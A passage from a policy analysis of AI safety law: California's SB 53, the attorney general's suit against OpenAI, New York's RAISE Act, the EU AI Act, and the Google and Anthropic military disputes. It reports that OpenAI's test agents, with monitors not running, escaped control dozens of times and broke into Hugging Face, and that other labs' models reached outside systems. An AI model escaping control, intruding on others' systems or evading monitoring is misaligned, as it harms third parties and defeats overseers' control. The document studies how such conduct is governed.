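Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The fines punish broken promises and missing reports, not deaths, so it is a little unfair to calculate, as the San Francisco Public Press did, that a $1 million fine for an incident with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life. Still, $1 million is very little to a company that could lose far more by delaying a model for a week. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden) points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so victims would have to sue under other laws.

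### A law that enforces the company's own promises

Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 "codifies" the industry's voluntary commitments. This is also the law's main weakness because, like an FTC deception case, it exposes companies with more ambitious commitments to more risk and rewards vaguer promises. For example, if a developer promises that three outside laboratories will each have 60 days to test every new model, the state can fine it for releasing one after 50 days. A competitor that promises only to "consider outside input where appropriate" can release its model immediately without breaking its promise.

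Publication partly counters this, because customers, journalists and employees can compare the two frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to explain why. A legislature that doesn't yet know which safeguards work may also learn more from companies' different approaches than from imposing one too early. But Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 threatened companies with fines for breaking them.

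The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent complaint under the law in February 2026, a month after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first coding model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not done so. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

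OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model in question. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long, and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, the promise does not restrict it much. California could give companies a reason to write clearly by telling courts to read unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies.

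### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and called the new one "watered-down".

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
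| Which dangers does it cover? | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Must OpenAI stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability? | Yes | The framework includes no such promise |
| Will outsiders test the models and safeguards? | OpenAI says it will work with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
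| Who decides whether safeguards are good enough? | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a defined role | The group has no such role |
| Does it apply to models that OpenAI uses only internally? | Yes | Mostly not |

The new framework improves on the old one by adding loss of control and manipulation as separate categories. But the promises that would constrain OpenAI most, such as stopping development, appear only in the old framework. OpenAI can correctly argue that SB 53 never required those promises, and this omission is the problem with the law. The last row of the table is harder for OpenAI to defend, because SB 53 explicitly requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing.

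It is also unclear how much the older framework still binds the company. The framework promises a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI was also supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, it classed GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity without having done so. OpenAI had announced a plan to revise the framework in August, but by then it already had the model that the new rules would cover.

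The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, is simpler and looks stronger. In the new framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document showed how its practices met specific legal requirements.

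That answer might work for cyberattacks, which OpenAI assessed under the old framework, but not for loss of control, because that framework has no category for it. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, it seems to have left the results out of reports that SB 53 requires. If it assigned none, it seems to have broken its own framework. The documents' wording may allow an innocent explanation, but OpenAI has not given one in its public response.

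Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, while the shares its nonprofit received in the restructuring implied that the company was worth about $500 billion. A fine would matter mainly because it would come with a public finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law. In February, the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating the first complaint. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

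### Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic also keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. It has revised that policy many times, and two of the revisions removed protections that outsiders had relied on.

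In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed that standard. The standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Defending against such insiders is very difficult, so the old standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic discovered this just as the standard was about to apply.

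The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It now promises to consider a delay in narrower circumstances and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. That argument may be right, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company replies that it had hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar limits, and they mostly did not. This is a reasonable explanation, but it means the promise was never as firm as it sounded.

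The risk reports have given outsiders something more specific to check. In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and concluded that the company had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and to notice when a threshold is near, so the error matters. It does not necessarily violate SB 53, because the law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and METR's finding does not establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR did much the same job as the independent auditors whom the legislature cut from SB 53, but Anthropic agreed to the review voluntarily, and a competitor can decline one.

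### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury
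- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of event might have applied. It requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test that a developer designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company, so the exclusion might not have covered everything they did. The state would still have had to show that the agents used deception and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

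SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. It would have required developers to file a report within 72 hours when, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed that bill. A reporting rule is most useful for near misses, because officials can act on them before anyone is hurt, but under SB 53 the state may not learn that a developer has lost control of a model until someone has been injured.

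On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own controls. OpenAI was the first large developer to request changes to the law, and the proposal would fix a real gap. The proposal would add relatively little to OpenAI's own burden, because it had already promised to monitor such tests, and would impose the same duty on its competitors. However, the proposal's definition of a serious incident seems too narrow, because it would apparently leave out an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems.

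Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A governor can direct state agencies but generally needs the legislature to create new duties for companies.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), his office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California's laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its nonprofit. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026),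 he accused them of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets the state sue over a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still come into the case, because a company that breaks almost any other law in the course of business also violates the Unfair Competition Law.

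Bonta had good reason to prefer the two older laws, because they let him ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 offers him only fines. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

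The amount per violation is small, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 failed tests were one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If the court instead counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under the same law and a similar one on false advertising. The court accepted a count of more than 200,000 violations.

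Bonta claims that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant watch, when it had removed some safeguards and missed or ignored signs of escape. Public evidence already supports much of this, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors were not running on the tests in question. The company also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta says he cannot tell because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

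The nuisance claim is less certain. Californian cities and counties used the same theory against companies that had promoted lead paint and won a $305 million settlement in 2019, but a judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021. Bonta has to persuade the court that risky experiments inside a company interfere with the public's rights even when most of them do no harm outside it. If he succeeds, a judge could order precautions that SB 53 leaves to OpenAI, such as better-isolated tests. The judge would also have to decide technical questions that an expert regulator might handle better, and the case could take years.

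In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's incident seems to have been the most serious, involving about 700 agents over two and a half days. That is a fair reason to start with OpenAI, but it would not justify failing to investigate the other two.

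Eight other states had already sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Those states can point to users who suffered, as in an ordinary consumer case, but they have to prove that the chatbot was responsible. California can show more easily what OpenAI's agents did, but its case is mostly about a danger to the public that has not yet caused much injury. If both approaches succeed, developers could be liable for careless testing as well as for harmful products, without any new AI law.

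### New York's law and federal preemption

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2025. It set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and required companies to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. It also let state officials read most of what a company redacted.

OpenAI and a political committee called Leading the Future lobbied New York Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the state's bill closer to California's SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put millions of dollars into the committee. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with text copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York. Most of the companies had not supported SB 53, but it became useful to them because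 a weak law in one state can limit how strict the next state's law is.

Hochul signed a compromise in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press is only partly right to credit the bill's sponsors with saving its stronger provisions. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and New York will have a dedicated office to oversee them. But the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

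Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo both states' work. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law.

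SB 53 has survived so far. In November 2026 California was still deciding how to implement it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad. The threat of losing federal money may still have discouraged states that depend on it from regulating AI.

There is a sensible case for a single national law. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a model that escapes in California can attack a hospital in Ohio. Anthropic told California's legislators that it would prefer federal rules, and in September Sam Altman called for federal regulation. SB 53 allows for this in part, since the state can let companies follow a federal rule on reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as California's. The main question is what Congress would replace the state laws with. If it banned them without setting a federal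 standard, developers could go back to breaking their own safety frameworks without a fine, and OpenAI would not have to publish its missing risk tiers.

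## The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and require it to take a model off the European market. California can fine a developer at most $1 million each time it breaks a promise in its safety framework. The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers many questions but had not fined any of them or restricted a model.

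### Which models the Act covers

All developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe have a few basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the group.

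*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model from theft and attack. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable.

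### The Code of Practice

Much of the missing detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Companies can sign at any time, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Other companies have to devise their own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they fell short during the first year, which ended in August 2026.

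Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy, and reports on each model before releasing it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for this purpose. As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but European officials can read its full reasoning and tell it if they find that reasoning inadequate. The code also gives developers five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. California allows 15 days and usually requires a report only if someone is injured.

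Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer appears on the list.

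Meta does not seem to have faced any consequences so far for refusing to sign the code. Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code could expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission may have sent Meta such requests privately. But the investigations it is reportedly preparing concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, although Meta has also disclosed that its models broke into another organisation's systems. Judging by these events, signing brings a company little advantage. It may help later, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

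### What the AI Office can demand, and the largest possible fine

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Christoph notes that this testing can include access to the source code. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

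A developer does not need the Office's approval before a release, so officials will often be dealing with a model already on sale. They cannot switch it off themselves, and if a company refuses to withdraw it, the Act provides for a fine. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the company could keep training and testing the model in California, where OpenAI's agents escaped.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

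OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $390 million. The maximum will be much higher in 2027, because it will then be based on OpenAI's revenue for 2026, which has grown quickly. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, the maximum is about $12 billion.

The Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about as many as the US Federal Trade Commission had working on privacy when it fined Facebook. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help with evaluations and alert the Office to dangers, but most of them have other jobs.

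In November, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a developer could keep a model out of the strictest category by understating how much computing went into it, and the Office might not find out.

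### The digital omnibus

The EU postponed other parts of the Act before they applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models and for the start of their enforcement did not change.

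Businesses had campaigned for a longer and broader delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. Some governments and CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also wanted a pause. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

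The Commission presented the omnibus as simplification and said that consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late, and several countries had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. More than 120 civil society organisations responded by calling the whole package, which also proposed changes to data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

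The Commission had a good practical argument for the delay, since a hospital cannot buy a compliant product if nobody has settled how to test for compliance. The omnibus also added some regulation by giving the AI Office more systems to supervise and banning AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. But the EU had chosen the original dates itself, then moved them because its own work was late. Companies learned that they could get a European deadline postponed shortly before it arrived. The EU did not postpone the general-purpose rules this time, although some of the same companies had asked it to pause them as well.

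### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

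By then the Commission also had to respond to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models reached the systems of three other organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

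OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

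The European Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a hearing before fining it, so four months without a fine does not show that enforcement is weak. It had also said in advance that it would rely first on technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers if those were not enough. But the developers had been subject to the Act's duties for a year before the incidents, and the discussions held during that year did not prevent them.

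The companies' best defence is probably the exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was such a prototype, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered the tests.

The Commission could argue that the exemption does not protect later tests of a model that customers can already buy, because once a model is on the market, its developer must assess risks that "may stem from the development" as well as from its use. This argument seems fairly strong for released models. Stanciuc also reports that officials might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is harder to apply to a prototype, since a model outside the definition should not create a duty to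 assess risks. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv, but it may have done so as a precaution.

The European law can apply before anyone is hurt but, if the lawyers are right, perhaps not before the model is on sale. That gap would be different from the one in California's law.

### What European fines and orders have changed

The EU has a longer record of enforcing three other laws against large platforms. The General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The Digital Services Act, on harmful content and design, allows up to 6%, and the Digital Markets Act, on the market power of the largest platforms, allows up to 10%.

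The fastest success did not involve a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act and threatened to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended them two days later. In August, 105 days after the case opened, it made a binding commitment not to bring them back anywhere in the EU.

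In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. These changes were modest, but the authority got them quickly, while ChatGPT was growing extremely fast.

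Meta took longer to change its practices. In late 2023 it gave Europeans the choice of paying for Facebook and Instagram or accepting full tracking for advertisements. The Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025 and warned of daily penalties if it did not comply. Meta then agreed to offer users a free version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, more than two years after it introduced the original choice.

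The largest data protection fine changed much less. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of a year's revenue, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator gave Meta about five months to stop. In July, before the deadline, the Commission approved a new agreement with the US government that made such transfers lawful again, so Meta never had to stop them. The agreement did give Europeans a new way to complain about American surveillance, but that resulted from negotiations between governments, not the fine.

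Companies can also change a practice while keeping most of its value to them. On the day it fined Meta €200 million, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Two months later, Apple loosened the restriction so that developers could send customers to another shop, but it introduced new fees on those sales, including a commission, which comes close to gaming the rule.

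In these cases, the threat of losing a product or feature worked faster than a fine. That is encouraging for the AI Office, which can also ask a developer to withdraw a model. But TikTok gave up only a minor feature in two countries, and OpenAI restored its service with only small additions. A developer would fight much harder to keep its best model on sale across the EU, where many businesses would by then depend on it.

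Fines have also been far below the legal limits. Apple's was about 0.15% of its annual revenue, though the law allowed 10%. If the Commission fined OpenAI at the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum, OpenAI would pay about $6 million. This is only a rough guide, because a break-in by escaped agents is not much like a dispute over app store rules. But it is a more realistic starting point than the $390 million maximum.

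The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. It took nearly two years to fine Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, from entering the country. A case against OpenAI and Anthropic may be easier to defend, since American regulators are investigating the same companies.

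A settlement like TikTok's might be the quickest useful result. Under Article 93, a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could commit to monitoring every internal hacking test and to telling the AI Office within days whenever a model escapes. The Commission would avoid years of litigation over the research exemption and could fine either company for breaking a specific promise. The companies would have less reason to offer these commitments if they expected the courts to rule that the Act does not cover their tests.

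## Google's Maven contract and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies sometimes turn down profitable work on principle, without a board, shareholder or regulator forcing them to. In 2018 Google gave up a military contract because its employees objected, and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise less than seven years later. In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts because it would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. It has kept the limits, but the government has tried to punish it severely for doing so.

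### Google's promise not to build weapons

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied image recognition software. When employees learned of this in early 2018, they wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 3,000 had signed it by early April and about 4,000 by mid-May, fewer than one in twenty of the staff. About a dozen people resigned.

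Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The staff objected that the military could use the results to choose targets. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to leaked emails, the contract was initially worth about $15 million, and Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Even that was only about 0.2% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, so the protest probably worried Google more than the lost income. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) suggested that AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon might still fear a similar revolt among their engineers.

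A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October, it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

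The employees had asked for a policy that Google would enforce against itself and its contractors. Google adopted a narrower policy that it could change at any time, and the outside council that was supposed to advise on it lasted nine days.

### Why Google dropped the promise

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

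The same people at Google reached a different conclusion in different circumstances. Pichai was in charge in both 2018 and 2025, and Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. The law does not explain the change, since it did not forbid Google to build AI for weapons in 2018 or require it to in 2025.

Google's staff had lost influence. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts, but the company did not. Engineers who could easily have found another job in 2018 had more reason to keep quiet by 2024.

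Google also faced more competition. OpenAI's ChatGPT had threatened its main business since late 2022, and rivals were moving into military work. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and Anthropic announced a partnership to supply those agencies with its own. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more respectable in the technology industry, and a new US president had taken office two weeks before Google's announcement.

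These changes came too close together for anyone to say which one led Google to drop the promise. But staff pressure had produced the promise, so the weakening of that pressure probably mattered a great deal. Competition gave Google a reason to drop it, and staff could no longer impose serious consequences for doing so. Google faced no legal penalty either, because the FTC's power to police deception does not stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

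Project Maven continued after Google left. Palantir became the main supplier of its software, which now provides intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. By early 2026, that software used workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave its other customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

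That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. For example, the military may legally analyse commercial data on Americans' locations and web use. Without AI, few agencies could combine such records to follow millions of people.

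Most of the dates below come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, orders that all Pentagon contracts for AI must allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept |
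| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the measures before her until she can rule on them |
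| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. The government had previously used such labels only against foreign companies. Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. Lin pointed out that invoking the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

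### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The serious argument behind these insults is that voters choose the president and Congress to decide what the armed forces may do. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, it takes part in a decision that belongs to elected officials, even though citizens did not elect its executives and cannot remove them if they get the decision wrong.

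The Pentagon also worried about relying on Claude during operations. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a warning. He wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up" during the next operation and left soldiers at risk, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company for permission in real time, which a commander under attack could hardly do.

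This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic did not contest the Pentagon's right to do that. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. But the argument does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why an aircraft-parts maker should not use it for payroll. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government but accepts that a company may criticise it and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then reserving control over lawful uses.

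The democratic argument would be stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because the military would then have no alternative supplier, whereas in February 2026 it had several.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each use in a different court. Lin heard the challenge under a 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Its two limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing there. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful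 retaliation for speech. She also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

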